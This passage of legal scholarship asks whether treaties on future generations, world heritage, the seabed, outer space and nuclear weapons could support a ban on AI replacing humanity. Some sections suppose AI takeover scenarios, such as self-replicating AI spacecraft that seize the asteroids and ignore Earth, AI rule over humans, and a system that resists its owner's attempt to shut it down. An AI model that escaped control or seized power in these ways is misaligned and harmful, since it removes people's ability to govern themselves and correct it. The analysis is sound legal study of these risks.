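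This points to a more modest version of the trust argument, in which states need not ensure that later generations exist but must not make their existence impossible. This version places no duty on couples to have children. It covers extermination and a loss of control in which AI systems decide whether people may reproduce, but not a population that dwindles by its own choice.

The conditional reading also excludes less than it seems to. Suppose a company builds a system in 2027 that kills everyone in 2070. Millions of the victims would have been born after 2027. They were a future generation when the company acted and later came into existence, so they meet the condition. If humans instead lost control to AI, people born later under AI rule would also meet it, because they would exist and could be worse off. If the system killed everyone in 2027, nearly all the victims would already be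 alive when the company acted, and their own right to life would protect them without any clause on future generations.

People who are never born matter most in the last stage of gradual displacement and in a chosen succession whose last voters die childless. An advocate most needs to invoke future generations in these cases, because no living person has an obvious complaint, but the conditional reading excludes both cases.

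### How two recent texts define future generations

*Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues, 2023) is the most favourable text for an advocate arguing against AI replacing humanity. Under Principle 8, each generation must act as trustees of the Earth for those to come. Principle 17 lists ways a state violates the rights of future generations, including "developing or using artificial intelligence systems that threaten" the full enjoyment of those rights. In their commentary on the Principles, Basson and colleagues add that some forms of AI development "may pose serious threats to human existence".

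Principle 1 of the Maastricht Principles defines future generations as those that "do not yet exist but will exist". A generation that never exists falls outside this definition, so its members have no rights that anyone could violate. The preamble gives slight support to a duty to continue humanity by describing human generations as "an unbroken continuum", but this describes how generations follow one another and doesn't require anyone to ensure that they continue.

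Basson and colleagues discuss a related puzzle, the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in 1984. Large policies change who meets whom and therefore who is born, so a person born after a harmful policy would often not have existed without it. This makes it unclear how that person can complain about the policy. The commentary answers that states can owe duties to a class of people without knowing who will belong to it, such as the residents of Mumbai at the end of 2180. This answer is reasonable when the question is who will live in Mumbai, but it does not help with whether anyone will live there.

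The Maastricht Principles are more useful in scenarios where later people do exist. Principle 5 gives future generations a right to self-determination, which people under AI rule could say they had lost. Under Principle 19, a state commits a violation if it fails to protect the right to work against foreseeable risks from new technology, which is relevant to an early stage of gradual displacement. But the Principles have little legal authority, because experts wrote them and states have not adopted them. The 58 people who endorsed them did so in a personal capacity.

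States adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) as an annex to *The Pact for the Future* (2024), a resolution that the General Assembly passed without a vote on 22 September 2024. It is therefore soft law with very broad support. In its preamble, states define future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet". In the *Zero draft of the declaration on future generations* (2024), these generations "are yet to come" and will "eventually" inherit the planet. The word "will" is a prediction in both versions, so states assumed that somebody would inherit the planet but did not promise to ensure it.

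The rest of the Declaration fits the conditional reading. States undertake to safeguard the "needs and interests" of future generations, but do not describe them as having rights of their own. They pledge to mitigate the risks of new technologies and prepare for "future global shocks", but never mention human extinction. An earlier United Nations brief, which refers to preparatory work for the Declaration, warned of poor management of "extinction-level threats". The Declaration mentions "declining birth rates" only as one of several demographic trends on which states should cooperate, which does not support the argument that a shrinking population already breaches a duty to future generations.

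### Could AI count as a future generation?

If the law accepted the successionists' view of AI as humanity's heir, the trustee argument would fail, because the trust would still have a beneficiary after the last human had died. The 2024 definition does not clearly exclude that view. It uses the word "generations" without the word "human", and the rest of it could fit future AI systems, which do not yet exist and would inherit the planet if succession happened.

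In its ordinary meaning, a treaty that sets "future generations" beside "present generations" is referring to people and their descendants, even though engineers also speak of a new generation of chips. Basson and colleagues write of the "descendants" of people now living and of "humans who will exist". The Declaration's references to children and youth, human rights and families support this meaning. The Rio Declaration begins by placing "human beings" at the centre of concerns for sustainable development, so it is hard to read Principle 3 as referring to anything other than people.

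Scholars who dislike this limit accept that it exists. Jones (2025), in *No Future for Future Generations*, criticises the concept of future generations in environmental law because it covers only humans, and in practice only some of them, and discusses whether lawyers can recast it. If lawyers widened "generations" beyond humans to protect animals or ecosystems, advocates for AI successors would very likely ask for AI to be included too.

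Article 3(1) of the Climate Convention is the safest of the clauses because it refers to "generations of humankind", not just "generations". The phrase still leaves room for argument about altered humans. A person with edited genes is plainly part of humankind, but a digital copy of a human mind might be a hard case. An AI system trained from scratch clearly falls outside the phrase, regardless of how its makers see it.

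A successionist could reply that the meaning of treaty terms can change, so "generations" could come to include AI. In 2009 the International Court of Justice interpreted an 1858 treaty that let Costa Rica use a river in Nicaragua for purposes of "commerce". The parties may have thought only of goods, but the Court held that the word also covered carrying tourists. When parties use a general term in a treaty without an end date, a court may presume that they expected its meaning to develop. Basson and colleagues rely on the same doctrine to bring future generations under human rights treaties written for everyone.

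Under this doctrine, a court must still interpret the term in the light of the treaty's object and purpose, and a reading that let a duty to protect humankind be met when no humans existed would defeat that purpose. The words "of humankind" were also included to narrow a general term, so they do not support a broader reading. The meaning of "commerce" changed because people's use of the word had changed, whereas governments do not now call AI systems future generations. If they began to do so consistently in applying a treaty, that practice could count as their agreement on its meaning. A drafter can exclude this possibility by writing "human generations".

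If a court accepted AI systems as future generations, people would still be beneficiaries, and states would owe a decent climate to both. But the ruling would weaken the case against AI replacing humanity, because a trustee who gave everything to one group of beneficiaries would at worst have divided the property unfairly.

### The case against future-generations language

Some international lawyers prefer not to appeal to future generations at all. In *Against future generations*, Humphreys criticises the phrase as it is used in the Climate Convention and in climate debate. He examines the ideas of sacrifice and legacy behind it, the scenarios people construct about the future, and discounting, which gives later costs and benefits less weight than present ones. He concludes that the appeal to future generations obscures important boundaries. In his view, people who claim a responsibility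 to an abstract future thereby turn away from urgent, concrete responsibilities to those alive today.

Wewerinke-Singh, Garg and Agarwalla, in *In Defence of Future Generations* (2023), reply that Humphreys takes too narrow a view of how people talk about generations. They find a broader and more nuanced discussion than he suggests in Indigenous law, environmental case law and legal practice, and argue that international law should include those perspectives as it develops. Humphreys answered them and another critic, Peter Lawrence, in *Taking future generations seriously* (2023).

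The Maastricht Principles, which Wewerinke-Singh helped to draft, partly address the worry about people alive today. Principle 7 requires states to remedy violations of living people's rights, partly to avoid passing those violations to the next generation. It also bars restrictions for the sake of future generations from placing disproportionate burdens on disadvantaged groups. Brown Weiss had already accepted that helping people now can use up what later people will need, but noted that short-term benefits "often go only to the few".

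Humphreys's objection also applies to AI, though he was not writing about it. If "present generations" are the trustees, then a farmer in Malawi has the same duty as the head of an AI company, although only the latter is building anything that could replace humanity. A rule against replacement would have to name the governments and companies with the power to cause it. An advocate who talks about people in 2180 may also overlook those who would die or lose their vote much sooner. When arguing against extermination and loss of control, it is usually better to begin with the rights of the living and add future generations in support.

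Chosen succession is a harder case, because a prohibition would make the living give up something they want for the sake of people who may never exist. Wewerinke-Singh and her co-authors can say that in many legal traditions a community includes its descendants, so its living members have no authority to end it. This answer is attractive and does not depend on the unborn having rights. But it is an argument about what a community is, and neither Rio Principle 3 nor Article 3(1) of the Climate Convention contains it.

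## Using heritage law: world heritage and the common heritage of mankind

Neither Rio Principle 3 nor the Climate Convention settles whether anyone must be there to inherit. Heritage law looks more promising, because a heritage is by definition something that people inherit. Two separate bodies of law use the word. Under the World Heritage Convention of 1972, states protect particular places on their own territory, such as temples and forests, and pass them on intact to future generations. The *common heritage of mankind* doctrine covers areas outside any state's territory, mainly the deep seabed, which no state may own and which states manage together for everyone's benefit. Its rules are mostly about mining and how to divide the proceeds.

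### A duty to pass things on

A White House conference in 1965 called for a "World Heritage Trust" to protect outstanding places "for the present and the future of the entire world citizenry", according to *The World Heritage Convention*, a history by UNESCO, the UN organisation for education, science and culture. In 1972, UNESCO's member states adopted the *Convention Concerning the Protection of the World Cultural and Natural Heritage*. One reason they gave in the preamble was that parts of this heritage need to be preserved for "mankind as a whole".

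On its own, that phrase has the same weakness as the first line of the UN Charter. But in Article 4, an operative clause, each state recognises a duty to protect and conserve the heritage on its territory and ensure its "transmission to future generations", and undertakes to do all it can, "to the utmost of its own resources".

Like "transmitting" in the 2025 climate opinion, "transmission" implies a recipient. A state could arrange for machines to conserve a cathedral perfectly in a world without people, but it could not transmit the cathedral to anyone. This makes the conditional reading of duties to later people harder to defend.

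The things a state must transmit are less helpful. Articles 1 and 2 cover monuments, buildings, sites, natural features and the habitats of threatened animals and plants, if they have "outstanding universal value". Each state identifies such places on its own territory, and a committee of states can add a place to the World Heritage List only if the state concerned consents. Article 6 also forbids a state to take "deliberate measures" that might damage heritage in another state, but damage by an AI system that had escaped its owner's control would hardly be a deliberate measure by any government.

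### The Tasmanian Dam case

In 1983 the High Court of Australia had to decide whether Article 4 of the World Heritage Convention obliges a state to do anything. Tasmania's Hydro-Electric Commission wanted to build a dam that would flood part of the Franklin River, in the state's south-western wilderness. Beech-Jones (2025), a High Court judge who grew up in the region, recounts the dispute in *Franklin Dam*. In September 1981 the state's premier, Doug Lowe, asked the federal government to nominate the area for the World Heritage List. His colleagues removed him two months later. A referendum that December offered voters a choice between two dams, and almost a third wrote "no dams" on the ballot paper.

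The next state government passed a law for the dam in 1982 and asked the federal government to withdraw the nomination. The federal government refused, and the World Heritage Committee listed the area that December. Protesters blockaded the site, and police arrested more than 1,200 people. In March 1983 Bob Hawke's Labor Party won a federal election after promising to stop the dam, and the new government prohibited the dam through regulations and an Act.

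Tasmania replied that the federal Parliament had no power to interfere. Australia's constitution lets that Parliament legislate on "external affairs", so the case depended partly on what the treaty required. If Articles 4 and 5 only expressed good intentions, there was no international obligation for the Act to carry out. Article 5 is mildly worded, providing that each state "shall endeavour, in so far as possible, and as appropriate" to take protective measures.

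In the High Court of Australia's *Commonwealth of Australia v State of Tasmania* (1983), four of the seven judges upheld the ban. They read Articles 4 and 5 according to the Vienna Convention's rules and found that Australia was obliged to take appropriate measures to preserve the area. Two of the three dissenting judges thought the articles imposed no such obligation, and the third did not decide the point. Sawer, in *The External Affairs Power*, explains that the majority could find an obligation despite the soft wording because a treaty can bind a state and still leave it considerable discretion over how and when it performs. This reasoning helps anyone who relies on a future-generations clause with words like "do all it can", because opponents usually say such words are too vague to be law.

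The ruling is a less complete victory than its fame suggests. Environmental Law Australia's *Tasmanian Dam Case* notes that listing alone would not have stopped the dam and that Australia also needed domestic legislation. Beech-Jones himself writes only that the Convention "arguably" imposed a duty, and a national court's reading of a treaty does not bind other states. Above all, the judges allowed the federal government to protect the river but did not force it to. Had Labor lost the election, the dam would probably have gone ahead even with the same treaty in force.

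### A list, a state and an object

The judges could enforce the duty to transmit because the treaty left them little to define. The area was listed and its boundaries were mapped, so they did not need a theory of what mankind's heritage is. Australia was the responsible state because the river lay there. Stopping the proposed dam would prevent part of the listed area from being flooded.

A case about AI replacing humanity would have none of these advantages. No committee has listed human self-government as heritage, and no single state has all of humanity on its territory. A new data centre also does no visible damage comparable to a flood. Gradual displacement is the hardest case, because judges would have to decide which of ten thousand office closures was the harmful act, equivalent to building the dam.

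A pending Australian case shows how a duty to transmit heritage might apply to slower harm. Friends of Australian Rock Art, a conservation group, has challenged a government decision on the North West Shelf gas project, which involves a 45-year approval period. Australian law bars the minister from acting inconsistently with national heritage management principles, which include transmitting the heritage "to all generations". In *Submissions of Amicus Curiae*, Puentes Riaño (2026), the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to a healthy environment, asked the Federal Court to consider what this principle means when climate change threatens irreversible damage to the heritage.

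In May 2026 the court gave her permission to be heard on only a few paragraphs. One states the rule that judges interpret a statute consistently with international law as far as its language permits. Another describes intergenerational equity as an "operative principle" of customary law, which goes further than the International Court of Justice did in 2025, when it treated the principle as a guide to interpreting other rules. But if a national statute already contains a duty to transmit, the applicant may need only a guide to interpretation.

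### Pardo's speech

The common heritage doctrine began with a warning about technology. On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, spoke about the ocean floor to the General Assembly's First Committee (*First Committee, 1515th Meeting*, 1967). He said that lumps of metal ore on the Pacific floor held enough manganese for 400,000 years at the 1960 rate of use, compared with 100 years' worth on land. The law at the time encouraged whoever had the technology to take the ore.

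Pardo worried about power as well as money. He said that some countries might use their technical lead to gain "near-unbreakable world dominance", and that an arms race and radioactive pollution would follow. Man's return to the ocean depths, he warned, "could mark the beginning of the end for man". A member of the US Congress had asked why Malta was in such a rush, and Pardo answered that governments should consider international control "before events take an irreversible course".

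Much of this could be said unchanged in a debate on AI. But the rules that grew out of Pardo's speech dealt with who owns the seabed and who profits from it. His fear for the survival of mankind, which had made the issue urgent, was largely absent from them.

Even the term "common heritage" was slow to gain acceptance. In his morning speech, Pardo quoted a resolution containing the phrase from a conference of lawyers and judges held that July. In a UN General Assembly debate in 1969, some delegations complained that the phrase lacked legal content. Its supporters cited a sub-committee's reply that every legal concept lacks content until states adopt it.

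That December the Assembly voted 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions, to declare that states and persons must refrain from exploiting the deep seabed until an international regime existed. In 1970 it adopted, with no votes against, a Declaration of Principles whose first article makes the seabed the common heritage of mankind. Goldie (2024) notes in *The Common Heritage of Mankind* that people often treat the two resolutions as a pair.

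The 1969 moratorium on deep seabed mining is an interesting model for AI, because it was meant to stop companies as well as governments from mining until there were rules. It was soft law, and many of the states with the technology to mine opposed it. Nobody mined the deep seabed commercially for decades afterwards, though probably more because of the cost of lifting ore from 5,000 metres than because of the resolution.

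### Mankind as owner of the seabed

Kuppuswamy (2025), in *Rethinking the 'Heritage of Humanity' in the Anthropocene*, identifies non-appropriation, shared management and peaceful use as the core elements of the common heritage doctrine. The benefits should go to everyone, with special attention to developing countries. Some lists add conservation for future generations.

States made the doctrine binding in the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982 and in force since 1994. It applies to the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, called "the Area", and to the minerals there. *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area* contains the main rules, in Articles 136 to 149. Article 136 declares the Area and its resources the common heritage of mankind. Under Article 137, no state, company or person may appropriate any part of it, and all rights in the resources are "vested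 in mankind as a whole, on whose behalf the Authority shall act". Article 140 requires that activities in the Area benefit mankind as a whole and that the Authority share the proceeds fairly.

The International Seabed Authority, an organisation of states based in Jamaica, has a legal mandate to act for mankind, which is rare in international law. In Article 311 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the parties also agreed never to amend the basic principle in Article 136, that the deep seabed and its resources are the common heritage of mankind. This makes the principle about as permanent as a treaty rule can be without being a peremptory norm. But Articles 136 to 149 do not mention future generations, and Article 140 concerns economic benefits.

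#### The 2011 opinion

A company can mine the Area under the Convention only if a state sponsors it. In 2010 Nauru, a Pacific island of roughly ten thousand people, was sponsoring such a company and feared that one accident could cost more than the country could pay. The Authority's council asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, what duties and liabilities sponsoring states have.

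The Chamber answered on 1 February 2011. Under Article 139, states have a "responsibility to ensure" that the companies they sponsor obey the rules. The Chamber interpreted this as a duty of due diligence, which a state meets through its laws and enforcement. Riskier activities require greater diligence, and measures that were once adequate may become inadequate as people learn more about the danger. Sponsoring states must also take a precautionary approach and ensure that the company assesses the environmental impact. The Chamber held poor countries to the same standard as rich ones, because otherwise companies would look for a sponsor with weak rules.

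A sponsor that has done all this is not liable, even if the company causes a disaster and cannot pay. The Chamber recognised this gap and suggested a trust fund to fill it. It also said that any party to the Convention might be entitled to claim compensation for damage to the Area's environment, because the duty to preserve it is owed to all. In 1966, by contrast, the International Court of Justice rejected Ethiopia and Liberia's claims over South West Africa because they had not established a legal right or interest of their own.

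This is a good example for AI of how international law can reach a private company through the state behind it. As protection against extermination, it has the same gap as Resolution 1540, because a state with good laws might not be in breach. A trust fund would not help either, since nobody would be alive to receive the money.

#### Mining without the Authority

The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention. It regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, and a 1980 federal law lets it license American companies. On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licensing. Within days the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for a permit to mine in the Pacific. Other subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, hold exploration contracts from the International Seabed Authority.

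The Authority's secretary-general objected that nobody may lawfully mine the Area outside the Convention's system. In July 2025 the Authority's council ordered an inquiry into whether its contractors were meeting their obligations. The responsible American agency changed its rules in January 2026 so that a company could apply for exploration and mining together, and the firm promptly filed a new application for a larger area.

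Since the United States is not a party to the Convention, the Authority's supporters must show that the ban on unilateral mining has become customary law. They can point to the 1970 Declaration, which the United States voted for, and to the Convention's acceptance by about 170 parties. The United States answers that supporting a common heritage in general never meant accepting this particular Authority. The Authority's supporters have the stronger argument on the broad principle, but the details of a licensing system are harder to derive from custom.

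Advocates of a rule on AI should take the dispute seriously because the United States is also home to several leading AI companies. States found it easiest to agree on the seabed while nobody could make money there.

The high seas biodiversity agreement supports the opposite conclusion. States adopted it in 2023, and it came into force on 17 January 2026, after the sixtieth ratification the previous September. The parties list "the common heritage of humankind" among their guiding principles, and in the preamble they speak of acting as stewards of the ocean for present and future generations. They also agreed to share benefits from the genetic material of marine life, including digital data on gene sequences. So states can apply the idea to information, which is more like an AI model than manganese is.

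### Weaker rules for space

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind", and Article II forbids "national appropriation" of the Moon and other celestial bodies. "Province" is a weaker term than "heritage", because it lets everyone go to space but creates no authority to govern it and no duty to share what a mission brings home. An American law of 2015 lets companies own the resources they extract in space, on the theory that taking rocks from the Moon is different from claiming the Moon.

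States tried to go further in the Moon Agreement of 1979. Article 11 makes the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind and obliges the parties to set up an international regime once mining is about to become feasible. Article 4 requires them to pay due regard to the interests of "present and future generations". An advocate would want this combination, and the agreement can serve as a model, but it has fewer than twenty parties. The United States, Russia and China, the three states most likely to mine the Moon, never joined, and Saudi Arabia withdrew with effect from January 2024.

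### Humanity itself as heritage

The boldest way to use heritage law against AI replacing humanity would be to declare humanity itself a heritage that every state must preserve and pass on to future generations. That duty would clearly rule out extermination.

No existing treaty protects humanity itself as heritage. The World Heritage Convention covers things people have made and certain parts of nature. A state could try to argue that its territory is the habitat of a threatened species, humans, but Article 2 refers to "animals and plants", and a court would probably reject the argument. UNESCO's members came closer in 1997 when they called the human genome the heritage of humanity, though only "in a symbolic sense", as Kuppuswamy points out.

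Calling humanity a heritage would also leave the same gap as the invented clause on humankind's continued existence, because people could survive under AI rule without any breach. Heritage protection gives a site boundaries, managers and a conservation plan, but includes nothing like a right to vote. An AI government that kept the human population healthy and reported on its condition each year would therefore be an excellent guardian of world heritage, even if people had no say in how they were governed.

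A narrower argument works better, because some World Heritage sites depend on people continuing to live there. The rice terraces of the Philippine Cordilleras were listed in 1995. In 2001 the World Heritage Committee added them to its list of endangered sites, partly because farmers were leaving and the terraces were falling apart. It took them off that list in 2012 after repairs and new local efforts. Article 11 of the World Heritage Convention includes "abandonment for any reason whatsoever" among the dangers that can put a site on the endangered list.

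If robots rebuilt the Philippine terraces after the last farmer left, the walls would be in perfect order, but the state would have failed to transmit a living tradition of farming. Under an existing treaty, then, states already treat the slow departure of people as a danger to counter, even when no one has acted unlawfully. This supports a rule against gradual displacement. But the duty covers only particular sites, so the Philippines could meet it at the terraces even if machines took over all office work in Manila.

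### Advanced AI as heritage

Another proposal would treat the most advanced AI systems like the seabed, as the property of mankind. No company or government could own them, an international authority would run them, and everyone would share the proceeds. Pardo's reasoning applies well here, since a few countries and companies have the technology and could use it to dominate the rest.

The seabed precedent is hard to apply to AI. The seabed lies outside every state's territory, and its minerals existed before anyone came for them, whereas AI systems run in data centres on some state's territory and companies paid to build them. States have been reluctant to share valuable things inside their borders. Kuppuswamy notes that in the Convention on Biological Diversity they chose national sovereignty over plants and animals instead of common heritage. Kuppuswamy also observes that the heritage concept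 was meant for "a shared, inert resource". An advanced AI system might resist its owner, and a treaty that gave mankind title to the system would not give anyone the means to shut it down.

Sharing only the benefits of AI would be easier, but it would do little to prevent replacement. An AI system that took over the world's governments and paid each living person an equal dividend would still comply with a benefit-sharing rule. Sharing the technology might make things worse. Article 144 of the Law of the Sea Convention promotes the transfer of mining technology to developing countries, and a similar rule for AI could increase the number of laboratories able to cause humanity's extermination.

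Shared management and inalienability are more useful. Under Article 137, the seabed's resources "are not subject to alienation", although the Authority may sell minerals once they have been recovered under its rules. If all rights in advanced AI belonged inalienably to mankind, no generation could free the systems or make them its heirs, because property cannot inherit from its owner. This would block a voluntary succession even if everyone alive wanted one. Successionists would call this slavery, and their objection would have some force if AI systems turned out to have interests of their own.

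Even then, the rule would protect mankind's ownership rather than mankind itself. A farmer's title to a field stops the neighbours from grazing cattle there, but it is the law on murder that forbids them to kill the farmer. If one of them does, the field passes to the farmer's heirs. In many legal systems a killer cannot inherit from the victim, and by analogy a company that wiped out humanity could not lawfully take over the seabed. But that rule only disqualifies the killer, so the prohibition on killing has to come from other law.

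Article 137 of the Law of the Sea Convention vests the seabed's resources in mankind, and Article 146 separately requires the protection of human life during activities in the Area. The drafters evidently distinguished between giving mankind ownership and protecting human life, since Article 146 would have been unnecessary if ownership already obliged states to keep mankind alive.

An advocate can answer that, unlike a farmer, mankind as a whole has no heirs, and that the parties promised never to amend Article 136, so they must have expected mankind to last for ever. This is probably true, and it could help a court to interpret an unclear duty in the Convention. But expecting mankind to survive does not oblige the parties to ensure that it does, just as a landlord who signs a 99-year lease expects the tenant's family to be around but has no duty under the lease to keep them alive.

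### Keeping space from machines

In the last application, AI competes with mankind for resources. Suppose a company sends AI-run spacecraft to mine the asteroids, which use the metal to build more spacecraft. Forty years later, the spacecraft control most of the usable material in the solar system and ignore messages from Earth. Nobody has died, but humans can expand beyond Earth only if the machines allow it. Musk's hope of spreading superintelligence to the stars could turn out like this.

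The ban on "national appropriation" in Article II of the Outer Space Treaty is a poor fit for AI-controlled spacecraft, because they are not a nation. The Moon Agreement and Article 137 of the Law of the Sea Convention also cover companies and individuals. Whether either rule covers an AI system may depend on whether a state has made it a legal person. If not, it can't legally own an asteroid, but it could still occupy one without the legal title that these rules deny.

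For a loss of control in space, Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty is much more useful than any heritage clause, although it does not mention mankind. It makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. A state whose company has launched spacecraft that no longer obey anyone is not supervising them and would have a hard time denying a breach. The United States, China and Russia are all parties. The duty arises long before the machines control the asteroid belt, so other states could complain as soon as a company launches spacecraft without adequate controls. Article VI does not cover systems that stay on the ground.

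Article I of the Outer Space Treaty calls the exploration and use of space the "province of all mankind," meaning that they are open to everyone. The treaty does not make mankind the owner of space or the thing it protects. If people died out, both activities would stop, but their extinction would not breach Article I. If a state launched machines into space, governments could invoke Article VI against it while people survived on Earth. If the machines then came back and killed everyone, no party to the treaty would be left to invoke it.

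## Arguing from human survival: nuclear weapons and irreversible harm

The seabed and space treaties presuppose that mankind will go on existing. States that negotiated treaties on nuclear weapons feared that it might not, and said so in the preambles. Nuclear weapons are also the closest parallel to advanced AI that international law has dealt with, because a few countries have them, they could kill nearly everyone, and their owners consider them too useful to give up. In 1996 the International Court of Justice had the chance to derive a prohibition from the survival of humanity, but it left the main point undecided. In 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted an argument of this kind by one vote, in an opinion about the climate.

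### Preambles that mention human survival

In the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, Latin American states agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of their region. They declared in the preamble that states must strictly observe the prohibition of war "if the survival of civilization and of mankind itself is to be assured". They added that because radioactivity persists, nuclear weapons are "an attack on the integrity of the human species" and may even make the whole earth uninhabitable.

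Nearly every state is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, whose preamble begins with "the devastation that would be visited upon all mankind by a nuclear war". The parties to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons recognise in its preamble that the consequences of these weapons "pose grave implications for human survival" and for the health of "current and future generations". Of the three preambles, only this one mentions both human survival and future generations.

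"Integrity of the human species" is the most interesting of these phrases for an advocate, because a species can survive and still lose its integrity. Someone might cite it against a future in which machines keep people as pets. But the phrase comes from a sentence about radioactivity, so the ordinary meaning of "integrity" there is freedom from physical and genetic damage.

The articles of all three treaties deal with nuclear weapons. Tlatelolco prohibits its parties from using or possessing them, the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits their spread, and the 2017 treaty bans them outright for its parties, none of which is a nuclear-armed state. No party made a general promise not to endanger mankind. States turned a fear about survival into duties about objects that inspectors can find and count. This is a good model for an AI treaty, but none of the articles applies to an AI system unless somebody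 connects that system to a nuclear weapon.

### The question and the Lotus principle

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permitted states to threaten or use nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". The Court answered in an advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). Twenty-eight states sent written statements, and the mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki spoke at the hearings.

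Some states objected to the word "permitted" because it implied that a state needs permission to use a weapon. In their view, a state may do whatever no rule forbids. They relied on the *Lotus* case, which arose in 1926 when a French steamer of that name hit a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight Turks died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. France argued that Turkey had to show a rule allowing the prosecution, but in 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's Court, held that France had to show a rule against it. The judges said that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed.

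If the *Lotus* principle applies to AI, a state may build a system that could replace humanity, or let a company build one, unless someone can identify a rule of international law against it. If the principle does not apply, the state must identify a rule that allows it.

In 1996 the International Court of Justice avoided ruling directly on the principle that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. The nuclear powers that took part had accepted, or had not disputed, that the law of war limits what they may do, so the Court thought the burden of proof made no difference. It still looked for a prohibition, observing in paragraph 52 that states make weapons unlawful by prohibiting them and that no rule makes a weapon's legality depend on specific authorisation. An advocate arguing against AI replacing humanity should therefore expect to have to prove that a prohibition exists.

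### What the Court found

In paragraph 35, the Court readily accepted that nuclear weapons have "the potential to destroy all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet", and that their use would seriously endanger future generations through radiation and genetic defects. It said it was "imperative" to take these characteristics into account, but the judges still needed a legal rule to apply, and they tried several.

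In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice first considered human rights and genocide. It held that the right to life still applies in wartime, but that the law of armed conflict determines which killings in war are arbitrary. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such, and someone could use a nuclear weapon to kill millions without that intent. The same difficulty would arise if an AI system killed people indiscriminately, which is one reason some lawyers have proposed a separate crime of destroying humanity.

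The opinion's best-known line on future people comes from its discussion of environmental law. In paragraph 29 the Court said that the environment is not an abstraction, but represents living space, quality of life and "the very health of human beings, including generations unborn". In the next paragraph, however, it doubted that states had meant their environmental treaties to take away the right of self-defence. It said instead that a government must weigh environmental harm when judging whether an attack is necessary and proportionate. Generations unborn were therefore a factor in applying another rule, much as intergenerational equity was in the climate opinion of 2025.

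The Court did not find a general ban in the treaties on nuclear weapons either, though it thought they might be "foreshadowing" one. It also found no ban in customary law. No state had used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but states disagreed about whether this was out of legal obligation or because the occasion had not arisen. The General Assembly had declared such use unlawful many times since 1961, though often with many votes against. A customary ban could not form as long as several powerful states relied on deterrence. The states leading in AI could block a customary rule against replacing humanity in the same way, by continuing to build AI and saying that they are entitled to.

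The Court was firmer on humanitarian law, the rules that protect people in war. It held that these rules apply to weapons "of the future" as well as the past, so nuclear weapons were not exempt for being new. Armies may never attack civilians or use weapons that strike civilians and soldiers indiscriminately, and the Court found the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with these requirements. This would help against an AI weapon that killed indiscriminately in a war, but much less against a laboratory accident in peacetime.

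In paragraph 2E of its formal reply, the Court concluded that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to the law of armed conflict. But it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them in an extreme case of self-defence, when its "very survival" was at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote carried the paragraph.

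The Court was less evenly divided about nuclear weapons than the tie suggests. Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma, three of the seven who voted against the paragraph, thought it too weak. Together with the seven in favour, at least ten of the fourteen judges believed that using nuclear weapons is generally or always unlawful.

The Court also held unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and bring the negotiations to a conclusion. It based this mainly on Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, an operative clause that has no equivalent for AI. When the Marshall Islands later sued nuclear powers over that duty, the Court dismissed the cases without deciding whether those states had breached it.

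### A state's survival against mankind's

Concern for the survival of states influenced the Court's result in 1996. In paragraph 96, the Court said it could not lose sight of every state's fundamental right to survive, but it did not add that mankind has such a right.

Bedjaoui, whose vote had carried paragraph 2E, was uneasy about how people would read it. In a declaration attached to the opinion, he wrote that a state that uses nuclear weapons to save itself may endanger all mankind, because the other side is likely to escalate. He thought it would be "quite foolhardy" to put the state's survival first without hesitation. Koroma (1996) was harsher. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma*, he argued that the Court had invented an exception for "survival of the State" that the Charter does not contain, and had in effect confirmed the claim that a state "can wipe out the rest of humanity"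 to save itself. Because self-defence is a right under the law, a court has to be able to determine its limits.

Governments could easily make the same claim about AI. Suppose two rival powers are each close to building a system that would give its owner a decisive military advantage. One knows that its system may escape control, but goes ahead because it expects to be destroyed if the other finishes first. Its lawyers would cite paragraph 96. The best answer is that self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter requires an armed attack, and a rival's research programme is not one. But paragraph 96 would still help the lawyers, because the Court has never said that mankind's survival takes priority over a state's.

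### Can a state have a right to end mankind?

*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* addressed a conflict that the majority avoided. It considered whether a state's urgent need to defend itself or the need to avoid imperilling the human species should give way when the state cannot meet both.

He argued first that if mankind were annihilated, states would disappear, and with them the basis of every right and duty between states. "A world without people is a world without States," he wrote. He read the Charter's promise to succeeding generations as resting on an unstated assumption that mankind would continue, and he considered that assumption fundamental.

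Shahabuddeen's dissent offers four ways to get from this assumption to a legal result.

1. An act that could wipe out mankind would destroy neutral states too, so it cannot count as self-defence, and the Charter's ban on the use of force applies.
2. The Charter assumes that mankind will continue, so it implicitly prohibits any act that would defeat the assumption.
3. Even without a prohibition, no state has a right to destroy mankind, because sovereignty exists only within a community of states and cannot include a right to abolish that community.
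4. *Lotus* concerned a collision at sea, so its principle does not extend to acts that could end civilisation. For those, a state needs positive authorisation.

The first is the most conventional, but it applies only when a state uses force, so it does not cover a company whose AI system releases a virus. The second has the same weakness as the seabed treaty, because states may assume that something will continue without promising to keep it going.

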